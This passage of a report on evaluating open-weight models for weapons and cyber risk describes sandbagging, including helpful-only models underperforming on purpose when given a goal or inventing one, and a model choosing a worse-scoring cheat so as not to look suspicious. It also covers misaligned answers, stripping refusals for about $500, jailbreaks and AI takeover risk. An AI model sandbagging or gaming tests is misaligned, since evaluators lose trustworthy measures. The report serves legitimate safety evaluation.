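This could affect help with laboratory work, where beginners often misunderstand why an experiment failed. A model that accepts a beginner's explanation is less useful than one that corrects it. Benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test wouldn't detect the difference unless their questions included a user's mistaken theory. The effect on real troubleshooting is therefore a guess, but if it exists, a helpful-only model would be less useful in practice than its benchmark score suggests.

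Most of the models also helped with harmful requests even when told to refuse in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. They could follow other system prompts. A model that simply followed instructions would have refused, so this result supports the possibility, raised earlier by Khursheed and colleagues, that helpful-only models merely have broken refusal mechanisms. It also means that an evaluator can't restore the safeguards with an instruction and use the same model as its own comparison.

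The helpful-only models also expressed less sympathy. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a break-up and then asked about something else, the ordinary models almost always expressed sympathy before answering, while many helpful-only models ignored the remark. This is another sign that the training changed more than refusals, though it has no obvious bearing on weapons.

### Political censorship without refusals

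Alibaba's Qwen models avoid subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, sometimes by refusing and sometimes by giving the party's line. Khursheed and colleagues counted both as censorship. In their paper's discussion, they gave rates for models that reason before answering. The refusal column below is their total censorship rate minus the share of answers that gave the party's line.

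| Model | Refused | Gave the party's line | Total censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, original | 21.0% | 72.5% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3.5, altered | 0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, altered | 5.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, helpful-only | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, helpful-only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, helpful-only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the two rows for Qwen3.5, the altered model no longer refused any of these questions, which a compliance rate would count as a complete success. But it gave the party's line on nearly all of them. Without reasoning, refusals fell from 20% to zero while slanted answers rose from 79.5% to 91.5%, so the total of the two fell only from 99.5% to 91.5%.

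This is probably the study's most important result for anyone testing hazardous knowledge. It shows that a developer can train a model to withhold information by refusing or by giving misleading answers, and that removing one behavior can leave the other in place. If a developer trained a model to do both when asked about pathogens, evaluators testing it after safeguard removal could mistake the misleading answers for ignorance. There is no evidence that the developers of the main open-weight models have trained them to give misleading answers about weapons. Evaluators could check for this by comparing a model's accuracy on hazardous questions with its accuracy on harmless ones of similar difficulty.

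The researchers' own compliance training made their Qwen models refuse less on these subjects and, in some cases, also reduced the slanted answers, even in Chinese. The training was entirely in English, and the basic version contained nothing about censorship.

### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging is a more direct threat to a capability test. Suppose a model could solve 70 of 100 tasks but deliberately gets 14 of those wrong. It scores 56, and correcting for refusals can't recover the missing points because the model hasn't refused anything.

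Khursheed and colleagues repeated a test that Meinke and colleagues designed in 2024, in which a model receives simple arithmetic problems. In one condition, the system prompt gives the model a goal, and the model then sees information suggesting that a high score would lead to retraining that interferes with that goal. A model that gets more problems wrong in this condition is sandbagging.

Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than ordinary Opus 4.5 when given a goal. In its written reasoning, the ordinary model often identified the situation as a test and rejected the setup, while the helpful-only model explicitly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The other existing helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts or less, so removing refusals does not generally increase sandbagging.

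The result also looks more like obedience than a hidden agenda. The researchers supplied the goal and the reason to fail, and the model acted on them. This does not show that Opus 4.5 conceals knowledge of biology, or that it would underperform on a CBRN test that gave it no goal. Such a test normally consists of questions, with no information about what a high score would lead to.

The danger is greater when that information gets into a test by accident. An agent that can search files might find a document about the evaluation and its consequences, and a helpful-only model given some other goal might act on it. The score would then be too low, and a developer could wrongly conclude the model was safe to release.

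#### Whether compliance training prevents it

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a model trained to comply with every request could still hold back on a test, because training that targets only open refusals might teach it to underperform without saying so.

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, had one team prepare five models, two of which secretly underperformed on certain tests. The other three behaved oddly but had no hidden ability. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing the models' internal activity, it had classified one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

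Compliance training didn't remove the underperformance. Training on correct examples of the test task did every time, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a better score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The method is hard to use for weapons tests because evaluators would need correct answers to tasks they are reluctant to write down. For open-ended tasks, good examples may not exist. Both sandbaggers were also built to sandbag, from a single Llama model. Models that underperform without being built to might be easier or harder to catch.

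*Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because it means falling short of an ability that evaluators may not know. Its experiment asks a model harmless questions plainly to establish what it can do, then asks them again with a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability test. The second round counts only questions the model got right the first time, so a lower score suggests that the note caused the drop. With real weapons questions, the subject itself reveals the purpose of the test, so there may be no plain version to establish what the model can do.

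#### A check on real biology tests

For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from its actual dangerous-capability evaluations. Of these, 597 came from biology tests of a helpful-only version and 403 from other tests of the final model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each transcript for refusals, deliberate errors and other suspicious behaviour, and a researcher read those that scored above a low threshold.

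Twenty needed a closer look, all from the final model's work on AI research tasks and none from the helpful-only version. Anthropic classified one as possible sandbagging. In that case, the model had found several ways to cheat and chose one with a worse score because a perfect result would look suspicious. In five others, the model said it refused to take part only after completing the task, so the refusal did not affect its score.

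No cases were found in 597, so the true rate of detectable sandbagging in those biology tests is probably below about 0.5%. This is the best direct evidence that sandbagging is rare in practice, but it comes from one model, and Anthropic calls the check lightweight. The check could only detect sandbagging that left a trace in the transcript, and reading transcripts was one of the methods that failed in the auditing game.

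### Giving the model a consistent character

Khursheed and colleagues found that most of the faults were avoidable. In addition to compliance training, they trained models on a written description of a coherent helpful-only character. Those models gave fewer misaligned answers, expressed less regret and obeyed more often when a system prompt told them to refuse. The Qwen versions also showed less political censorship. Compliance with harmful requests stayed high. The models still tended to validate delusions, despite training meant to prevent it.

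To check whether they had merely hidden the misalignment, the researchers had the models answer harmful requests and then asked questions designed to reveal a desire for power. One variant became slightly more misaligned after the harmful requests, but remained much less misaligned than the other helpful-only models. The researchers also searched informally for other triggers and found none that worked consistently, although the models did behave worse when they answered without reasoning first.

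The same variant, which was also trained on synthetic documents about the character, had the most settled identity and very rarely expressed regret. It also sandbagged significantly more than the ordinary models and the other helpful-only ones. Its written reasoning mentioned that a good score would hinder its assigned goal. It occasionally underperformed even without an assigned goal, after making one up, such as being deployed or keeping its knowledge from being removed.

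This is more worrying for CBRN tests than the Opus 4.5 result because the evaluator doesn't have to supply the goal, although the test still included a threat of retraining. It also complicates the choice of which model to test, because the version that appears most coherent and least reluctant in conversation may be the most inclined to hold back. Good behaviour in conversation therefore doesn't prove that a model is making its full effort on a test.

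### Whether the knowledge survives

The evidence is fairly consistent that factual knowledge remains despite all these changes. FAR.AI's Llama models kept their WMDP scores, and the helpful-only gpt-oss kept its performance on general tests. The altered Qwen3-32B is the most useful case because Khursheed and colleagues found this same model egregiously misaligned. Zhao and Dong (2025), who made it, measured refusals on 100 harmful requests and ability on two harmless tests, GPQA and a set of 64 maths problems. The table shows their results for three sizes of Qwen3.

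| Model | Refusals, before → after | Graduate-level science, before → after | Maths, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89% → 0% | 66.9% → 62.6% | 87.1% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86% → 0% | 60.3% → 59.1% | 81.6% → 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 0% | 57.6% → 51.5% | 75.0% → 63.3% |

The 32B model lost 4.3 points in science, or about 6% of its original score. The same proportional loss would lower a virology score from 50% to 47%, which would rarely change a conclusion. A model can therefore become badly misaligned and still keep most of its knowledge. The 8B model lost more, especially in maths, so evaluators can't assume the damage is always small. None of these tests covers weapons-related subjects.

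A helpful-only model is usually close enough to the original for tests made up of separate factual questions. There is less reason to assume this for long tasks that depend on judgement, persistence and correcting the user, because the faults that Khursheed and colleagues found are more likely to matter there and almost nobody has compared the two versions on such tasks. In one comparison, reported in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's helpful-only version did slightly worse than the ordinary one at carrying out a hidden task without a monitor noticing.

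A realistic test of an open-weight model should include some of these faults, because a misuser who strips the model's safeguards crudely will get the same sycophancy and inconsistency that the evaluator sees. But someone more skilled could avoid many of these faults, as Khursheed and colleagues did.

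## Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3: tests by outside researchers and governments

Anyone who can download an open-weight model can test it, with or without its safeguards, so evaluations don't depend on the developer's cooperation. Outside testers have examined several Kimi models, which are made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

Yong and colleagues published *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* in April 2026. Their tests cover CBRN weapons and explosives, and compare K2.5 with two closed models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. They also removed K2.5's safeguards, reportedly for less than $500.

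Making K2.5 comply with harmful requests cost $500, which individuals and small research groups can afford. OpenAI assumed that an attacker modifying gpt-oss would have at least $1 million, or 2,000 times as much, to spend on making the model more skilled. In OpenAI's biology tests, however, most of the improvement came from compliance, so $500 may buy most of what a misuser wants.

### Kimi K3 and the government testers

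Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. Their preliminary assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) covers only cyber capability, not whether K3 could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon.

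When the testers asked K3 to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and to attack a simulated network, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either. Someone who wanted this kind of help would have had little need to remove the safeguards. Refusals also probably did not lower K3's scores, much as gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking exercises.

The exploit test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Models earn credit for intermediate steps as well as finished exploits. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. But K3 didn't achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 cases. The most capable models achieved it in an average of 20.

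The attack on the simulated network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. The testers had given the model initial access to the network, which had no active defenders and was built with a route for the attack.

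The testers switched off the separate filters normally applied to the US closed models, which makes this a reasonable comparison of capability. K3's overall cyber ranking is uncertain, though, because it is based on ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

The tests did not include a version of K3 with additional training, so the scores are a lower bound on what someone with the weights could achieve. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

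### GLM-5.2: refusals that depend on the format

Two weeks before the K3 assessment, CAISI published a longer report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. The report includes biology, but tests only whether the model's safeguards work.

GLM-5.2's refusals of cybersecurity tasks depended heavily on how the task was presented. CAISI wrote 30 single requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, each lasting up to 300 turns, and it never refused. A tester who used only one of these sets would have concluded either that the safeguards were fairly strong or that there were none, depending on the set.

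The biology test consists of sensitive questions that CAISI keeps private. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the US models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models did. The US models were tested with the filters that ordinary users encounter, while GLM-5.2 had no added filters, as when someone runs it privately. This fairly compares what users can get from each product, but it doesn't separate the effect of refusal training from that of the filters.

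CAISI also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. These jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a tester who counted only how often a jailbreak produced an answer could overestimate how much it helped.

None of the models that CAISI tested had lost its refusal training. CAISI acknowledges this and treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Its report also covers general science. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on the hardest part of GPQA, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8's 90.9%, but those questions have no particular connection to weapons. Reflection AI's virology results for GLM-5.2 are more informative about the model's potential for biological misuse than anything in CAISI's report.

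### Kimi K2.6 and biological software

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from RAND, a US research organisation, examined whether AI agents could help people without specialist training use the software that biologists use to design and analyse proteins. It tested three open-weight models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, and four closed ones.

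In the first part, each model had to name a suitable program for a task. The multiple-choice version listed 53 programs to choose from, and the open version listed none. Some questions described only a function, such as designing a protein, while others gave a scenario with a particular organism and goal. The scenarios deliberately included some risk.

Six of the seven models scored above 80% on the plain multiple-choice questions, and open and closed models did not differ appreciably. Every model did worse on the scenarios. The closed models often refused, or their developers' filters blocked the request, but this happened much less often with the open models.

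The open models answered nearly every question, so refusals can't explain most of their errors. Their accuracy still dropped on the scenario questions. Lee and colleagues caution that these questions were a separate set and may have been harder, so the drop doesn't prove that biological context in particular makes models less accurate.

In the second part, the models had to operate two of these programs. They often succeeded, but most did not succeed every time, and success depended on the protein involved. Many failures came from mishandled data or from mistakes in working without supervision. Giving the models more biological information in the prompt did not reliably help, which suggests that a user with biological expertise might not know what information an agent needs.

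In the design task, Lee and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the agent ran appropriate code and met some basic requirements. They did not assess whether the resulting protein would work. They also left the models' refusal training in place. This probably had little effect on the open models' scores, since those models refused so rarely, but the closed models' scores understate what those models can do.

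### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, has tested models whose safeguards had been removed. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the first results of the group's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July. The pilot collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and covered 26 of about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up if the model refused.

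Two of the 27 models were open-weight models that third parties had altered to stop refusing. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27, 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content. A grader that checks only for refusal phrases would count these responses as safe.

If the responses were divided evenly, each model gave about 92, and the margin of error on the 89% would be about six percentage points, so the true rate would still be very high. This result agrees with the near-complete compliance that FAR.AI and OpenAI obtained from altered models. It is weaker evidence about safeguard removal in general, because only two altered models were tested and neither was made for the study.

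Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only around a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. They complied with 17% to 42% of otherwise identical requests, depending on the reason the user gave.

The pilot also graded usefulness. Around a third of all responses gave what Tech Against Terrorism calls usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds. Since 43% of responses were not full refusals, nearly a quarter of those apparently gave no such help. The figures are rounded, but they show that a model can answer without giving useful help, even when graders don't require that anyone has tried the answer in practice.

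Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer on CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond readily available information, and nine gave answers that were actionable and technically accurate. These counts don't show how often the models gave such answers. The accurate answers included procedures for explosives, so the result does not mean that nine models could help with a biological weapon.

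Unlike a human trial, the pilot did not measure whether these answers helped anyone get further.

### Compliance mistaken for capability

The 89% and 100% figures are compliance rates, and a model can comply by giving a wrong answer. They therefore don't show that someone could get nearly any dangerous information from the altered models.

Suppose one altered model answers all 100 dangerous requests in a test and gets 20 right, while another answers 60 and gets 42 right. The first complies more often, but the second gives more than twice as many correct answers. Ranking models by compliance would wrongly rate the first as more dangerous, and could also make a small, old model look more dangerous than a strong recent one.

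In CAISI's biology test, graders check what share of certain relevant keywords appears in a response. Vague answers score low, but an answer that contains all the right terms and gets the relation between them wrong can score as high as a correct one. CAISI discloses this limitation by describing the test as measuring "compliance and detail, not accuracy", though a headline about the model answering dangerous biology questions would probably omit it.

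A wrong answer could still injure the person who follows it or encourage someone to keep going. Tech Against Terrorism argues that the severity of a model's assistance matters more than how often it declines, and that a refusal rate doesn't measure safety. By the same reasoning, the compliance rate of an altered model doesn't show how dangerous it is.

Correct answers may not be enough to enable misuse. The models in RAND's study could usually name the right program for a straightforward task but were less reliable at operating one. Someone misusing a model would need both skills, then a working design, and then the means to make it in a laboratory.

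Evaluators often report compliance, partly because it is easy to measure. A language model can recognise most refusals, but judging whether an answer about a pathogen is correct takes an expert or a reference answer written by one. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts for the BioTIER refusal benchmark by hand, and each prompt went through three rounds of approval. Even so, SecureBio has not yet graded the quality of the responses, though it plans to.

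Compliance rates are still useful for checking a capability test. If an altered model refuses almost nothing but scores low, evaluators can rule out refusals as the main cause of the low score.

### What outsiders can and cannot do

Outside testers can run open-weight models without going through the developer, as CAISI did when it downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Other testers can check the result next year by running the same files. This is harder with closed models, which change without notice. Over three months, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk biology prompts rise by almost 30% after Google added API-level refusals, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing less.

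Testers of closed models also depend on the developer for a version without safeguards. When SecureBio assesses a model before release, it asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, and it states publicly if its access was insufficient. It had access to GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, with the developer interface's biology filter switched off. With an open-weight model, a capable outside team can make its own helpful-only version and test it for as long as it likes.

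The largest models are expensive to run, however. At one byte per parameter, a model with three trillion parameters takes up three terabytes, so it needs at least 22 of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold its weights. Many academic groups don't have that many chips. They can pay a hosting company to run the model, as RAND did, but the company may not let them alter the weights. The company's setup can also affect the results, so CAISI avoided hosted versions. It warns that safeguard tests in particular may come out differently on them.

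Outside evaluators also have to work out how to get the best performance from a model they did not build. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. Evaluators cannot do this for dangerous capabilities if the developer has not published any scores for them. An error in the setup could then go unnoticed and make the model look safer than it is.

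Small differences between separate tests deserve caution for the same reason. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later, a difference of about a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2. K3's lead still holds because both models' scores in the joint assessment come from the same source, but comparing K3's score there with GLM-5.2's July score would exaggerate the gap.

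A developer has its own training system, knows what data went into the model and can repeat parts of the training. OpenAI used all of this in its far larger effort on gpt-oss. An outside team that fails to improve a model's biology skills can't easily tell whether the model has reached its limit or the team's methods were too weak.

Outside evaluators may have better tests than developers do, because they can keep their questions out of the developers' training data. SecureBio keeps one set of questions entirely private and compares models' scores on it with their scores on the rest. It also puts distinctive strings of text in its test files so it can tell if the files have leaked. It gives developers only overall scores and forbids them to train on any part of the tests.

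This secrecy makes the results harder for others to check. SecureBio also withholds findings it considers hazardous, though it says whether the omissions affect its conclusions. It shares reports with developers before publication so they can identify confidential business information, but it does not let them remove unfavourable results. METR's review of gpt-oss, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval before publication.

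Being independent of the developer doesn't give evaluators any power over the release. The UK and US institutes published their assessment of K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, and they had no evident way to delay that.

A developer can try to limit a model's dangerous capabilities before releasing its weights. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general coding skills. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It planned to release the model's weights by November 4. Outsiders with the weights can test whether the removal worked and how much further training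 it takes to restore the removed skills, but Moonshot could act on their results only in its next model.

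## Inkling and Code World Model: release decided by comparison with existing open models

Two US companies have justified releasing open-weight models by arguing that these added no significant risk beyond that of models people could already download. Meta argued this in 2025 for Code World Model (CWM), a programming model. It published its test scores but did not remove the model's refusals. Thinking Machines Lab made the same argument in 2026 for two general-purpose models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It removed their refusals but published no scores for the altered versions.

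### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on July 15, 2026 and Inkling-Small on July 30. Neither was among the most capable models of the time, so the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add materially to the risk that existing open-weight models already posed. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test.

Its own staff tested what the models knew about CBRN weapons and hacking, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested the models for general misuse and with harmful prompts in text, images and audio. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

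Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. FAR.AI, which had measured the safety gap in Llama and Qwen, tested CBRN and cyber capabilities. According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models or, "where relevant", no meaningfully weaker safeguards. The company does not say which of these findings applies to FAR.AI's work, or whether FAR.AI tested a version without refusals.

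Finally, Thinking Machines trained helpful-only versions of both models and ran its own CBRN and cyber tests on them. These versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk".

Thinking Machines calls this last test a study of worst-case capabilities, but the only training it describes is for compliance. OpenAI, by contrast, also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. The Inkling study therefore gives at most a lower bound on what a skilled person could achieve by misusing the model.

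Neither that account nor Thinking Machines Lab's card for Inkling gives a score for the helpful-only versions. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats the safety section of the Inkling card almost word for word and adds no results. FAR.AI does not appear to have published a separate report.

The cards do give general scores, which offer some indirect support. Inkling scored 87.2% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, behind two models already available to download, GLM-5.2 (89.5%) and Kimi K2.6 (91.1%). If skill with weapons follows general ability, Inkling was not ahead of those two models in that skill either.

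But Thinking Machines doubts that the two always go together. It suggests that much dangerous biology knowledge comes from particular documents in the training data, not from general reasoning. Its own two models show that knowledge and reasoning can diverge. Inkling-Small scored 2.3 points higher than Inkling on GPQA but less than half as much on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall (20.6% against 43.9%). These scores aren't enough to tell which model knows more about pathogens.

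### Why the missing scores matter

Thinking Machines reports that removing refusals "did not reveal substantially greater capability". This could mean that the models had little dangerous capability to reveal, or that the tests consisted of harmless questions that the released models already answered. The altered models could also have still refused some questions, or the training that removed refusals could have damaged them enough to cancel out any gain.

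The effect of removing refusals also depends on the test. Removing gpt-oss's refusals hardly changed its scores on most harmless biology tests but sharply raised its score on questions about creating a biological threat. If Thinking Machines used harmless tests, we would expect it to find no change and can learn little from the result, but the same result on openly hazardous questions would be surprising and need explaining.

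A company that finds its model too dangerous will probably not release it. Because of this selection effect, the assessments that accompany releases nearly always reach a favourable conclusion, and readers learn little from that conclusion alone.

Developers have good reason to withhold hazardous questions and answers, but an overall score seldom reveals anything dangerous, and OpenAI, Meta and Reflection AI all publish such scores. SecureBio, an outside tester, has also published results from its tests of unreleased models, including the unwelcome conclusion that the help these models could give expert planners "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

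*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with a proposed reporting standard. It argues that developers should publish their evaluation methods so that others can scrutinise them, because testing before release is sometimes rushed and the science is young.

### Code World Model: scores without safeguard removal

CWM has 32 billion parameters. Meta released it in September 2025 with the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, which has a later version dated May 11, 2026. Meta compared CWM with three open-weight models: Llama 4 Maverick, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters.

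Meta's framework describes two catastrophic outcomes in this field. CB1 is the spread of medium-impact chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. CB2 is the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. Meta concentrated on biology, and its only chemistry test was the WMDP quiz.

The company built two of the tests with Frontier Design Group and outside experts. For the BioKnowledge Proxy, the experts identified laboratory work relevant to an attack, then wrote questions about less harmful agents with similar properties. The questions cover practical know-how and failed experiments. The BioProtocol Proxy has 400 questions based on 60 protocols for low-risk organisms. Both tests are closer to weapons work than WMDP is, but they are multiple choice. In BioLP-Bench, a public test, models must instead find the mistake in a laboratory protocol and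 explain it in their own words.

| Test | Human experts | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | – | 78.1% | 86.4% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| WMDP, chemistry | – | 64.6% | 76.5% | 65.9% | 73.3% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33.0% | 32.7% | 41.8% | 38.5% | 47.4% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 22.0% | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
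| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 31.2% | 39.4% | 33.2% | 48.1% |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, one correct answer | – | 69.5% | 71.8% | 71.1% | 76.5% |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, several correct answers | – | 28.7% | 40.7% | 35.2% | 42.2% |
| BioProtocol Proxy | – | 43.6% | 46.0% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| BioLP-Bench | – | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

Meta concludes that CWM consistently scores at or below the level of the other models, but on BioLP-Bench CWM outscored Qwen3-Coder by more than the margin of error. The case for release still holds because gpt-oss did better than CWM on every test in the table, so someone who already has gpt-oss would gain little biological help by switching to CWM.

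The evidence is weakest on Meta's own two tests, which are among the closest to the real danger. gpt-oss scored higher than CWM on both, but the margins of error overlap.

The results look less reassuring by an absolute standard, because Code World Model, a fairly small programming model, scored about as well as expert biologists on the three tests with a human baseline. Meta still rated the risk "moderate", the level at which its framework permits release, because the models it was compared with did as well or better.

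Meta counted refusals but did not remove them. CWM refused none of the biology or chemistry questions, so refusals did not lower its scores. gpt-oss refused 3.75% of the single-answer BioKnowledge questions. Counting all of those refusals as correct answers would raise its score from 76.5% to about 80% and widen its lead over CWM.

This count covers only the tests in which models had no tools. In Meta's hacking exercises, gpt-oss sometimes described a general strategy without carrying it out, and Meta called these responses possible "soft refusals". OpenAI had reported that gpt-oss never refused the hacking exercises OpenAI ran. The model may have behaved differently in the two setups, or the companies may have counted refusals differently.

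Meta excluded malicious fine-tuning from its evaluation because it assumed that a misuser would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for an open-weight model, since one expert can alter the model and publish the result for everyone else. Retraining CWM would also take comparatively little compute because the model is small. Meta says it intends to include malicious fine-tuning in future evaluations.

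Because Meta published its scores, readers can compare them with other groups' results. Meta measured 40.7% for the released gpt-oss on virology questions without images. In OpenAI's study, the altered versions scored between 36.4% and 42.2% on a set of the same size. These similar scores suggest that neither company made a serious error in running this test. Readers can't make a similar check for the altered versions of Inkling.

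### The argument from marginal risk

The reasoning behind both releases is that nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are already public, and a determined misuser will choose the most capable model available. Publishing a new model that is no more capable than that one doesn't help the misuser. Withholding it would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model without making anyone safer.

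In symbols, let *B* be the dangerous capability of the best model that people can already download, and *N* that of the new one. After the release, the best available capability is the larger of the two, so

added capability = max(0, *N* − *B*)

This is sound if a single score captures everything that matters to someone misusing the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models with equal scores might differ in how easy they are to run or retrain, or in how often they make things up.

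Hardware is one such difference. In compressed form, Inkling-Small runs on a single Nvidia B300 chip, while Inkling needs four. Thinking Machines considered accessibility and concluded that neither model meaningfully broadens access to dangerous capability, because models of equal or greater strength were already downloadable. But more people can use a model that needs a quarter of the hardware, even if it is no more capable. In this case the release probably changed little, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is about the same size as Inkling-Small, was already available.

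*Beyond the Binary* rejects the premise of this argument. It recommends opening a model only when there is credible evidence that developers can effectively mitigate the risks. It explicitly excludes precedent as a reason for release, so the existence of one dangerous model does not justify releasing another.

### How small increases add up

If developers released only models with *N* no greater than *B*, and could measure both exactly, the best available capability would never rise. In practice, they promise only that a release adds no "material" or "significant" risk, which leaves room for small increases. If each release can exceed the previous best by *t* points, then after *k* releases

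best available capability = *B* + *k* × *t*

Suppose the best open model scores 40% on some test, a model becomes dangerous at 60%, and developers regard three points as immaterial. If each new release scores three points higher than the last, the seventh passes the threshold, yet each developer can truthfully report that its own model made no material difference.

This could happen without anyone intending it, because existing tests are too imprecise to detect such small increases. Meta's 95% margins of error on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test are about eight or nine points either way, so a three-point increase would fall well within them.

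A stricter rule would not solve the problem unless every developer followed it. When a less cautious company publishes a more capable model, *B* rises for everyone, and more cautious companies can then release models up to the new level.

Wallace and colleagues warned of this danger in their study of gpt-oss, which is why they recommend considering absolute risk as well. Scores have risen since then. On virology questions, GLM-5.2 scored about 14 points higher in 2026 than the best altered version of gpt-oss had in 2025, although SecureBio had revised the questions in between. Comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date would show the accumulated increase, which a comparison with the latest release hides.

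### The case for tolerating some dangerous releases

Some people would accept open-weight models above a danger threshold for their other benefits. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimates that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. His baseline is a world in which only well-guarded closed models have this ability.

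The estimate is an average over outcomes, most of which involve no deaths. Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points or a deadlier pandemic. Greenblatt stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. In a comment on the essay, Vasco Grilo calculated that the estimated deaths would add about 4% to the deaths expected worldwide from epidemics, based on the average since 1900.

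Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits probably outweigh this downside. His main concern is that far more powerful AI systems could escape human control, which he gives roughly a 30% chance. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study a model's internals, retrain it and work with helpful-only versions. Releases also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

Greenblatt puts expected deaths from AI takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. One year's 100,000 deaths is about one part in 16,000 of that, so open weights would need to reduce the larger danger only very slightly to compensate. But nobody has measured whether they reduce it, and he concedes that they might increase it by helping outsiders build more capable systems. Even a tiny increase would make the release much worse.

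Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases, and would regard one as "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. He also thinks people mainly worried about loss of control should not campaign against them. He would probably not accept the release of models that can significantly accelerate AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help. He thinks models that can accelerate research on new biological weapons are probably too dangerous to release as well, though he is less sure.

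He considers it unacceptable to release such a model without effectively evaluating its risk, and wants independent experts to be able to comment publicly on the evaluation. He also wants developers to filter virology out of the training data and support stricter screening of DNA orders.

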